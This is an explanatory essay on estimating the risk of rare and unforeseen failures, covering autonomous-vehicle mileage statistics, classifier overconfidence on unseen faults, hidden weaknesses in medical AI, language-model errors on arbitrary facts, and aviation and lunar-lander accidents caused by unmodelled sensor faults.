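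Two hypothetical cars each meet a dangerous situation once per million miles. The first has 10 causes, each occurring once in 10 million miles. The second has 10,000 causes, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. Engineers drive each car 50 million miles and fix each cause perfectly the first time it appears. They will probably find all 10 causes in the first car, and on average they will remove about 99% of its risk. In the second, they will find about 50 of the 10,000 causes and remove about 0.5% of the risk.

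Good-Turing estimation can help tell these cars apart. Without repairs, each would meet about 50 dangerous situations over that distance. Hardly any cause would appear just once in the car with 10 causes, while nearly every observed cause would in the car with 10,000. The count has to come from a period with no fixes, because if engineers repair each cause as soon as they see it, every observed cause appears once in both cars, and the estimate is close to 100% either way.

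Koopman's argument depends on how heavy the tail of road hazards is, which it does not establish. A long list of rare classes does not by itself make the tail heavy. A small share of rare diseases accounts for most rare-disease patients, so if a developer added diseases in order of prevalence, the share of patients covered would rise quickly at first.

### Adding prior evidence to tests

Littlewood and Strigini's result does not rule out using strong evidence from outside the test, such as an analysis of the design. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine that evidence with the test results, starting with a prior (a probability distribution over possible failure rates) based on the outside evidence and updating it with the results. But when a test has produced no failures, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and few assessors could defend every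 detail of one.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target." The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Zhao and colleagues apply it to deaths per mile in autonomous vehicles. The American figure for human drivers in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a vehicle would need 275 million miles without a death to match that with 95% confidence, which is the rule of three again. Suppose instead that an assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable prior, the other 10% of the probability sits at a rate just worse than the human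 one. If $p$ is the human rate and $\epsilon$ is one hundredth of it, the odds that the vehicle is the safe kind after $n$ miles without a death are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$$

The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test miles only have to multiply the odds by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles. An assessor who was 10% sure at the outset would start at 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires.

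So most of the saving comes from the 90%, and it is hard to see how an assessor could be sure enough of that number. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, and on how often similarly verified systems turned out to be free of dangerous faults. But the 90% is a belief about a level of safety that no road test has come close to checking. Confirming that a vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27.5 billion miles of road testing without a death. For unmodelled failures, the method's weakest point is that verification tests a design against requirements somebody wrote down, so it gives little protection against a failure nobody thought of.

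The method at least limits what a confident assessor can claim. With this prior, no amount of failure-free driving supports a rate below the original target. Deaths during testing also greatly increase the mileage required. To show a rate 20% lower than that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the conventional method requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one about 79 billion.

Changes to the vehicle weaken the evidence further. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same software version. Zhao and colleagues allow some evidence to carry over. Suppose the company releases version B after version A has completed its 69 million miles. An assessor who is certain that B is no worse needs no more miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs about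 170 million more. The same calculation applies to moving an unchanged vehicle to a new city. The software that failed on Ariane 5 had flown successfully on Ariane 4, so an assessor could easily have been overconfident that it would do no worse on the new rocket.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred, even an assessor who tries to interpret it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. They add that treating successive decisions as independent is an approximation at best. For example, a car that misjudges one moment on a foggy road is more likely than usual to misjudge the next.

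### What driverless mileage can support

Autonomous vehicles have driven far enough to settle some of these claims. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American areas up to June 2026. They were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. They were in about 180 crashes with any reported injury, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers.

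These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent analysis also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% below for crashes with injuries. The 68% depends partly on the researchers' judgements about which minor incidents a person would have reported to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

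Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three of its areas, meaning it recorded none there. The rule of three implies that these clean records should carry different weight.

| Area | Driverless miles | 95% upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
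| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of a lower rate, and the Austin record is just sufficient evidence of one. In Atlanta, vehicles that crashed as often as human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

Deaths are too rare to estimate in the same way. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the news site tucson.com, describes one death in federal reports for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was hit by another car. If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo vehicle, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of about 11 deaths per billion miles, almost exactly the 2013 human figure. Counting this death, whoever was at fault, raises the bound to about 17 per billion, even if it were the only one.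 Waymo does not claim a reduction in deaths and says that it has too few miles to detect one.

The total also combines many software releases, because splitting it would leave too few miles for each. From April to June 2026 the fleet drove about 50 million miles, or nearly 4 million a week. A release that stayed in service for eight weeks would cover about 31 million miles. Human drivers would have six or seven serious crashes over that distance, so it is enough to check one release for serious crashes. Showing that a single release matches the human death rate would take about 70 weeks without a death or a software update.

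A rate of one failure in a billion hours is even harder to demonstrate. At an average of 15 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 18 million hours. If a particular kind of failure had never occurred in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its rate of about one in 6 million hours.

A fleet can also have a low crash rate and still repeat a specific failure. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports Koopman's criticism that aggregate safety figures can make unusual cases seem less important. Waymo vehicles have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software in 2025 to correct this. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) describes a new federal investigation into whether the recall worked. According to The Machine Record's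 *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place. The failure persisted, but the fleet has grown quickly, so it may now happen less often per mile. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents would not have affected its crash rate.

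## What does a model do with a case it has never seen?

A classifier has to give an unseen case one of the labels it already has. The probability it assigns to that label, often called its confidence, can be higher for a fault nobody recorded than for the faults in the training data.

### How a wrong label gets a high probability

Suppose a classifier uses vibration to sort pump faults into three classes: worn bearing, bent shaft and loose mounting. For a typical worn bearing, its raw scores are 2, 0.5 and 0, which the softmax formula converts to 74%, 16% and 10%. Then a pump develops a cracked impeller, which is not on the list. The crack happens to produce the same pattern of vibration as a worn bearing, but three times as strong. In a simple linear classifier the scores could grow in proportion, to 6, 1.5 and 0. The probability of a worn bearing is now

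$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + e^{1.5} + e^{0}} = \frac{403.4}{403.4 + 4.5 + 1} \approx 98.7\%$$

The classifier assigns a higher confidence to its label for the cracked impeller than to its labels for the worn bearings it was trained on, because the new reading is further from the boundary between classes. The new reading is also further from all the training examples, but the confidence formula doesn't include that distance.

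Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from each of the original scores gives −8, −9.5 and −10, but the probabilities are still 74%, 16% and 10%. If three low scores indicated that no label fitted, the probabilities would not reflect it.

The 98.7% is the probability of a worn bearing given that the fault is one of the three on the list. Suppose 1,000 pumps give this strong reading, and 900 of them have a cracked impeller, which is not on the list. Of the other 100, 99 have a worn bearing. The classifier's confidence is about right for those 100 pumps, so a test on known faults would show good calibration. But "worn bearing" is the correct diagnosis for fewer than 10% of all 1,000 pumps.

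Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications* that a fault-diagnosis network would still predict "healthy" or "faulty" if someone fed it random noise instead of data from a machine.

A model can be unsure about a fault it has never seen. The fault may fall near the boundary between two labels, where both get similar probabilities, and some methods use this to detect new cases. The signal is weaker when the new fault closely resembles a known one.

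### What an average hides

Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 95% of patients whose disease is in its training data, and 2% of patients have a disease that is not. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 0\% = 93.1\%$$

If a model is 95% accurate on the diseases it was trained on, and 200 of 10,000 patients have diseases it has never seen, it misdiagnoses all 200 of them and 490 of the others. Those 690 errors lower its overall accuracy to 93.1%, a drop that would not alarm many hospitals. If the developers then raise accuracy on the known diseases to 97%, overall accuracy rises to 95.1%, but the same 200 patients still get wrong diagnoses. A test set that contains only the known diseases would include none of these patients.

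An average can also hide a weakness within a known class. Lung cancer, for example, includes solid tumours and "subsolid" ones, which look hazier on a scan. If subsolid tumours make up 5% of cases, and a model finds 75% of them and 95% of the rest, it finds 94% overall. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification. They used three techniques to measure it:

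- **Schema completion:** experts add the missing finer labels to the test images, then measure performance on each subset.
- **Error auditing:** someone looks through the model's mistakes for a type of case that keeps recurring.
- **Algorithmic measurement:** software groups similar images without using labels, and the researchers look for groups with many errors.

They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Because that is the top of the range, it doesn't show how large a hidden weakness usually is. The Mayo Clinic's heart patients without the usual dip in their electrocardiogram were a subset of this kind.

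Seven years later, finding the subsets is still the hard part. Hospitals commonly break down results by recorded attributes such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this misses unrecorded differences in the image signal. It adds that grouping images by a network's internal representation can also miss them, because training encourages the network to ignore variations irrelevant to its task, so the representation may have lost the difference that explains the errors. Some training methods try to improve results for the worst-performing group, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that they typically assume developers can identify the groups, at least approximately. Its method, CAPRA, tries to find useful subgroups when that information is missing.

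*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis in which AI detected 84.2% of melanomas and 83.7% of basal cell carcinomas but only 60.3% of squamous cell carcinomas. A single detection rate for all skin cancers would hide this gap. Squamous cell carcinoma is common, so a shortage of patients probably doesn't explain it. Researchers have concentrated on melanoma, which was the only subject of 15 of the 37 reviews, although it makes up less than 2% of skin cancers.

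Merkel cell carcinoma is a skin cancer 40 times less common than melanoma, according to *Color Analysis of Merkel Cell Carcinoma*. Roughly 2,500 people in the European Union develop it each year, and about 1,000 of them will die of it. Doctors often mistake it for a harmless cyst or a basal cell carcinoma. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* describes a system called Mihm that detects five types of lesion, including basal cell carcinoma. Its developers say it does not detect Merkel cell carcinoma and plan to add a check for it in cases that look like basal cell carcinoma.

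This is a stated limitation, not a measured error rate, but it shows how such errors do not show up in the usual statistics. The system's sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma is the share of actual basal cell carcinomas that it finds, so that figure would stay the same even if the system labelled every Merkel tumour as a basal cell carcinoma.

### Learning from a single patient

A model could learn to recognise a disease from a single patient in its training data, but a single strange record may also be a clerical error. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that when data have a long tail of rare cases, a model may have to memorise such examples to get close to the best possible accuracy.

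Memorising has a specific meaning here. A model memorises an example's label if it gives the right label after training on the full dataset but probably would not after training on the same data without that example. The degree of memorisation of example $i$ is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - \Pr(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

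For a typical X-ray of pneumonia, the difference is close to zero, because the model can learn the same thing from thousands of others. For the only photograph of a child with progeria in the training data, it could be close to one.

In the hospital used earlier to illustrate Good-Turing estimation, 300 of the 10,000 patients have a diagnosis that appears only once, and 120 diagnoses appear exactly twice. If we leave out each patient in turn, exactly one other patient with the same diagnosis remains in 240 of the 10,000 cases (two for each of those 120 diagnoses). So about 2.4% of future patients should have a diagnosis that the hospital has recorded once. A model that treated all 300 single examples as noise could lose up to 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. Each of these diagnoses affects only about 1 future patient in 12,500, so the loss is noticeable only because there are so many of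 them.

If most of the single records were clerical errors, there might be only five diagnoses with two patients each, because random errors seldom repeat. The same calculation would then give 0.1%, and ignoring the single records would do almost no harm.

These counts show whether single examples are worth learning as a group, but not which are genuine rare cases and which are errors. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, says that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare group. Deleting outliers to clean a dataset may therefore remove examples of rare diseases, while keeping every outlier also trains the model on mistakes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory. It also warns that memorising can reduce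 accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

Memorising one patient with a rare disease helps a model with the next only if the second patient resembles the first more than they resemble people with other diseases. This may not hold, because two patients with the same genetic disease may have different symptoms, and a model with one example cannot tell which features belong to the disease and which to the person. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, suggests that memorising can help a model deal with new combinations of rare features, such as a rash seen in one patient and a heart defect seen in another. It also notes a common concern that a model may retain sensitive data. With a rare disease, the memorised example could identify the patient.

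Memorising the hospital's records cannot help diagnose the estimated 3% of its future patients whose diseases do not appear in them. A language model may have an advantage with these patients, because its training data may include descriptions of their diseases from other sources.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A language model cannot work out some facts from anything else it has read. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on how often a base model gets these facts wrong. A base model has learned to imitate a large body of text but has not been trained further to be helpful or accurate.

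Their theorem covers what they call arbitrary facts. Their main example is birthdays, where each question has one correct answer that is equally likely to be any of the candidates and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to give wrong birthdays at least 20% of the time. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern someone whose birthday was not in the data. The model has no information about that date, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

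The theorem itself subtracts several corrections from this figure. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, $N$. $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 18%. With 10,000 examples instead, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem would therefore be no use for a typical hospital's records, even if diagnoses were arbitrary facts.

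Calibration is the condition that makes errors unavoidable. A model is calibrated in this theorem's narrow sense if the answers to which it assigns more than a certain probability have the same total probability in the model as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$, the difference between these two totals, towards zero, since a simple rescaling of the probabilities would otherwise improve the model's imitation of the text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would a program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and declined all others. Both would be badly calibrated, because the text they are supposed to imitate usually gives an answer. The theorem therefore does not show that every language model must invent facts.

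Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration only if it also stops producing statements that were not in its training data. If it keeps producing them, more data alone cannot eliminate the errors. Their proof assumes that, given the training data, all missing statements are equally likely to be true.

That assumption fails for a disease with a learnable pattern. Suppose a genetic disease disables an enzyme that breaks down a fatty substance. The substance builds up in certain organs, which determine the symptoms. A model that has read about the enzyme and similar diseases could connect these symptoms to the cause, even if it had read only one description of the disease or none. Symptoms are evidence about a diagnosis in a way that a person's name hardly ever is about their birthday. The share of diseases mentioned once in the training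 text is therefore not a minimum error rate for diagnosis.

Some facts about a disease are nearly arbitrary, such as the code Orphanet assigned to it. A model asked for the code of an obscure disease can only recall it, look it up, guess or decline.

Further training could teach models to decline more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns an average of 0.3 points and abstaining earns none. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level, $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With $t$ at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same guess would lose an average of 6 points.

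A strict threshold of this kind is better suited to questions about birthdays than to medicine. If there is a 30% chance that a patient has a treatable disease, the doctor will want to know. A more useful form of abstention would be to list the disease as a possibility, along with how uncertain it is.

### Language models and real hospital notes

Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested language models on the 145 patients whose rare diseases they had found in the notes of MIMIC-IV. They extracted the phenotypes (observed features such as symptoms and abnormal test results) from each patient's discharge summary. They then asked five open models, which anyone can download, to rank the ten most likely rare diseases. The table shows how many of the 192 recorded diagnoses the models ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten.

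| Model | First place | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 18.2% | 30.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 13.0% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9.5% | 17.9% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 70B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 22.6% |

The highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3, included 77 of the 192 diagnoses in its lists. For each of the other 115, it listed ten diseases, none of which was the recorded one. It included five more diagnoses than Qwen, too few to show that it is better. OpenBioLLM had extra training on biomedical text but did considerably worse than Llama 3.3. It is built on an earlier version of Llama, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training.

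All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current system could do. The hospital setting may be more informative. The top-ten scores were about 35% lower than those in an earlier study that used billing codes as labels. Patients had an average of 128 phenotypes, in some comparisons more than ten times as many as in public benchmarks. Hospital records include details that published case reports usually leave out, such as an old knee injury or the side effects of a recent course of antibiotics.

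Eiz AlDin and colleagues attribute most of the failures to ranking rather than missing information, because patients typically had at least one phenotype that Orphanet lists for their disease. This is weak evidence, since one matching feature out of 128 may be something like fatigue, and by their own count a single phenotype can be associated with more than 1,000 rare diseases. They also found that patients whose diseases the models named had more of the documented features than the others, which suggests that unusual or poorly documented cases are part of the problem.

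The study cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from rarity. To find out, researchers would need to give the same models equally long records of patients with common diseases, or compare rare diseases that have many published cases with those that have few.

### An unseen fault in a gearbox

Engineers can test the effect of an unseen class more directly by withholding a fault from training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence for Gear Fault Diagnosis in Motor Drives*, Sahoo, Wang and Blaabjerg (2024) trained several neural networks on vibration from a laboratory gearbox, fitted in turn with gears that had no fault, a missing tooth or a chipped tooth. All the networks were fairly accurate on these three conditions. The researchers then tested them on the withheld fault, an eccentric gear, which turns around a point away from its centre.

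Two standard networks gave conflicting probabilities for the eccentric gear. Each had to divide 100% among the same three labels, all of them wrong. A third network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, gave every label low confidence. An engineer using only one of the standard networks would have seen no conflict.

Some of the wrong labels would be more harmful than others. If a network reports a missing tooth, a technician will probably open the gearbox and may find the real problem, but if it reports no fault, the gear keeps running. The test covered one withheld fault on one rig, so it shows that standard networks can label an unseen fault differently from one another, but not how often they do. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis with Uncertainty Estimation Through Evidential Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that such networks can also misclassify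 new faults with high confidence.

### When a broken sensor looks like a broken machine

A faulty sensor on a healthy machine is also an unseen case if the training data came only from working sensors. In *Reliable and Intelligent Fault Diagnosis with Evidential VGG Neural Networks* (2023), the same group simulated sensor failure by adding extreme high and low values to vibration recordings from bearings. One of their datasets had classes for a normal bearing and nine kinds of bearing damage, but none for a broken sensor. A standard classifier with those ten outputs would have to label any sensor failure as a condition of the bearing.

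It might well choose damage, because a cracked bearing also produces sharp peaks. Each time a ball rolls over the crack, it causes a small knock. One common measure of how peaky a signal is, kurtosis, divides the average fourth power of the readings by the square of their average square:

$$K = \frac{\text{mean}(x^4)}{\left(\text{mean}(x^2)\right)^2}$$

The readings $x$ are measured from their average. A healthy bearing often has a kurtosis of about 3, and knocks from a crack raise it. Suppose a loose cable makes one reading in 1,000 jump to ten times the typical size. The mean square rises only from 1 to about 1.1, but the mean fourth power rises from 3 to about 13. The kurtosis is then about 11, which would normally suggest damage, but the bearing is fine.

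The two signals do differ in their timing. Knocks from a crack recur at a rate that depends on the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions, while a loose cable usually produces spikes at irregular intervals. A model could learn this difference if its training data included both. If all the recordings come from working sensors, sharp peaks always accompany real damage, so the model can score well without using their timing.

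A sensor fault can also make a damaged machine look healthy. If a vibration sensor's mounting comes loose, less high-frequency vibration may reach the sensor, making the knocks from a cracked bearing harder to detect.

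## What happened when sensors failed in ways that designers had not modelled?

Aircraft, spacecraft and cars act on sensor readings, so a fault that nobody modelled can cause a crash, whereas in a laboratory it leads only to a wrong label. Investigators and operators have described several such cases in enough detail to compare what the designers expected with what happened.

Of the systems involved, only Tesla's driver-assistance system learned from data. Engineers wrote the rules for the others by hand, so those accidents show the limits of designers' foresight rather than of machine learning. In each case, the designers may have never imagined the failure, judged it too unlikely to matter, or expected it but misjudged its consequences.

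### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Nearly everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. A smaller drop followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The cause was a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The A330's flight computers therefore push the nose down when the angle seems too large.

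Three separate units supplied the computers with air data. Two minutes before the first drop, one unit began sending spikes, while the other two worked normally. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official investigation, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), traced many of the spikes to the unit's processor. It was intermittently attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another, as if an altitude had been labelled as an angle.

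The flight computers had a filter for false readings. For most quantities they took the median of the three values, so one wild value could do little harm. For the angle of attack they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, because the sensors' positions on the aircraft affected the airflow they measured. The filter worked as follows:

1. The computers compared all three angles. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, they stopped using the current readings.
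2. For the next 1.2 seconds they used a remembered value instead.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next readings from sensors 1 and 2 as valid.

A single spike did no harm because it was over by the third step. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it. On Flight 72, that spike read 50.6°. The computers averaged it with the normal reading from another sensor, got 26°, and pushed the nose down. The median of the three sensors' readings would have been a normal angle.

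The filter caught almost all of the many false angles on that flight. In over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340, the ATSB found no other case in which false data from one unit had made the aircraft pitch down. The spiking had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of the units' operation. European certification guidance classed a failure of this severity as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and set a nominal limit on its probability of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per flight hour. One event in 28 million hours is within that range.

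Airbus had considered that a false high angle might push the nose down, but had not identified this way it could happen. The maker of the air-data unit had listed each part's possible failures and their consequences in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), but the list did not include the spikes. Neither company had seen repeated spikes of this kind before.

Airbus redesigned the filter in 1991 and 1992 after flight tests exposed a problem with an earlier version. Engineers tested the new version for that problem and ran the other tests already on their list. They would not realistically have tested it with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless somebody already suspected a weakness there.

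The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw without knowing how the unit might fail. They would have had to test the filter with every type of input in each of its operating modes, and especially as it switched between them. That is too much work for a whole flight-control system but more reasonable for one small, critical part.

Finding the cause of the spikes would have been much harder, since even the investigators never found it. They judged most triggers unlikely, including a software bug and electromagnetic interference, but could not confirm or rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip.

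The unit's self-tests didn't catch the fault either. They checked that values were within the permitted range, but they did so before the step where the labels got mixed up, and most of the spikes were within that range anyway. The pilots received a stream of warnings, but before the nose dropped they got no instruction to switch off the faulty air data. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew followed a new procedure and switched the data off after 28 seconds.

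Airbus then removed the 1.2-second memory from the software. The new version monitors each unit's angle of attack for inconsistency and, if it finds any, rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

### A correct altitude rejected above the Moon

Permanently rejecting a sensor can also be dangerous. In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land an uncrewed spacecraft on the Moon. According to SpaceNews, the lander measured its altitude with a laser rangefinder, and its software compared the measurements with a running estimate. The software treated a large gap between the two, called a residual, as a sign that the sensor had failed.

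As a Japanese moon lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude jumped. ispace (2023) reports that the software classified the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the altitude measurements from then on. But Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* states that the altimeter was working and its measurements were correct.

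The lander continued using only its estimated altitude, which reached zero when the lander was still about 5 km up. By then it was upright and moving at less than 1 metre per second, as it should have been at touchdown. Descending the remaining 5 km at that speed would have taken at least 83 minutes, but the lander ran out of fuel and fell.

A large residual shows that the measurement and the estimate disagree, but not which is wrong. The designers had included the filter to keep the lander stable if a hardware problem produced a false altitude reading, but they had not allowed for a correct reading that differed greatly from the estimate.

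ispace names a change of landing site as a major contributing factor. The company made the change after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The crater was no mystery, since NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter had mapped the Moon's surface years earlier.

Adjusting the filter's threshold would not have fully solved the problem. A filter that rejected any measurement more than 1 km from the estimate would catch a broken sensor that was wrong by 2 km, but it would also reject a working one above a 3 km cliff. Raising the threshold to 4 km would accept both readings. The software needs other information, such as a terrain map or a second instrument, to tell the two situations apart.

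Permanent rejection is also less risky on an A330, which has two other air-data units, than it was on the lander, which had only an estimate that was already wrong.

The designers' original worry was reasonable, though. ispace (2025) attributed its second lander's crash in June 2025 to an anomaly in the laser rangefinder. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that the corrected software had worked, according to the company, and that engineers had narrowed the hardware problem to four possible causes.

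### Frozen sensors that agreed

A comparison between sensors can also fail if the faulty ones agree. In November 2008, maintenance workers rinsed an Airbus A320 leased by XL Airways Germany without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Three days later, the aircraft made a check flight before its return to its owner. FlightGlobal reports that water had entered at least two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude. *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008) states that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and kept the same positions for the rest of the flight.

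A system that votes among three sensors treats the one that disagrees as faulty, which works well if sensors fail independently. In this case, the rinse caused two sensors to freeze at similar, plausible angles, so the system treated the only sensor that could still move as faulty.

Near Perpignan in France, the crew slowed the aircraft at a fairly low altitude to check its behaviour at low speed, not knowing that ice had blocked the sensors. They expected the stall protection to activate, but *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors had disabled it. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. Flight Safety Foundation also lists the crew's lack of training and experience in check flights among the contributing factors.

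The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring flight-computer software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. The rule's stated purpose was to prevent the opposite effect, in which the protection activates when it shouldn't and keeps pushing the nose down. A frozen sensor can either disable a safeguard or trigger it, depending on the angle at which it sticks.

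### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it.

On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS read about 21° too high. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the reading jumped to about 75° soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on both flights until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

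The Lion Air fault was a bias, one of the most familiar sensor faults. Boeing had also considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure that could cause such an activation, or the other warnings that failure would set off. The accident crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with those warnings.

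### The Airbus A320 software action

Data can also go wrong after leaving a working sensor. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to preliminary information in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's air accident investigators, the BEA, this probably happened during a switchover between two of the computers that move the control surfaces. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report of January 2026, summarised in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

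Four weeks after the flight, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then issued an emergency order requiring changes to about 6,000 aircraft. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the fix for newer aircraft was essentially to reverse a recent software update.

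The cause is uncertain, despite the scale of this response. EASA (2026) describes a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor". It acted because, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement might put more load on the aircraft than its structure could bear.

Space scientists quoted in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) called the event "uncannily similar" to Qantas Flight 72. Both aircraft pitched down unexpectedly, but investigators never established that radiation caused the Qantas spikes, so the causes may differ.

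Radiation was a known hazard before 2025. In 2011, the ATSB had warned that particle strikes were a growing risk as electronic devices got smaller, and that certification rules had no specific requirements for them. If going back to the older software removed the weakness, the update had probably introduced it or made it worse. Zhao and colleagues allow for this possibility when they ask how sure an assessor is that a new version is no worse than the last.

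### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and accelerate under the driver's supervision. It uses neural networks that Tesla trains on driving data and relies on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and to warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The document that opened the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), counts nine incidents, one of them fatal, and lists six more recent ones for examination.

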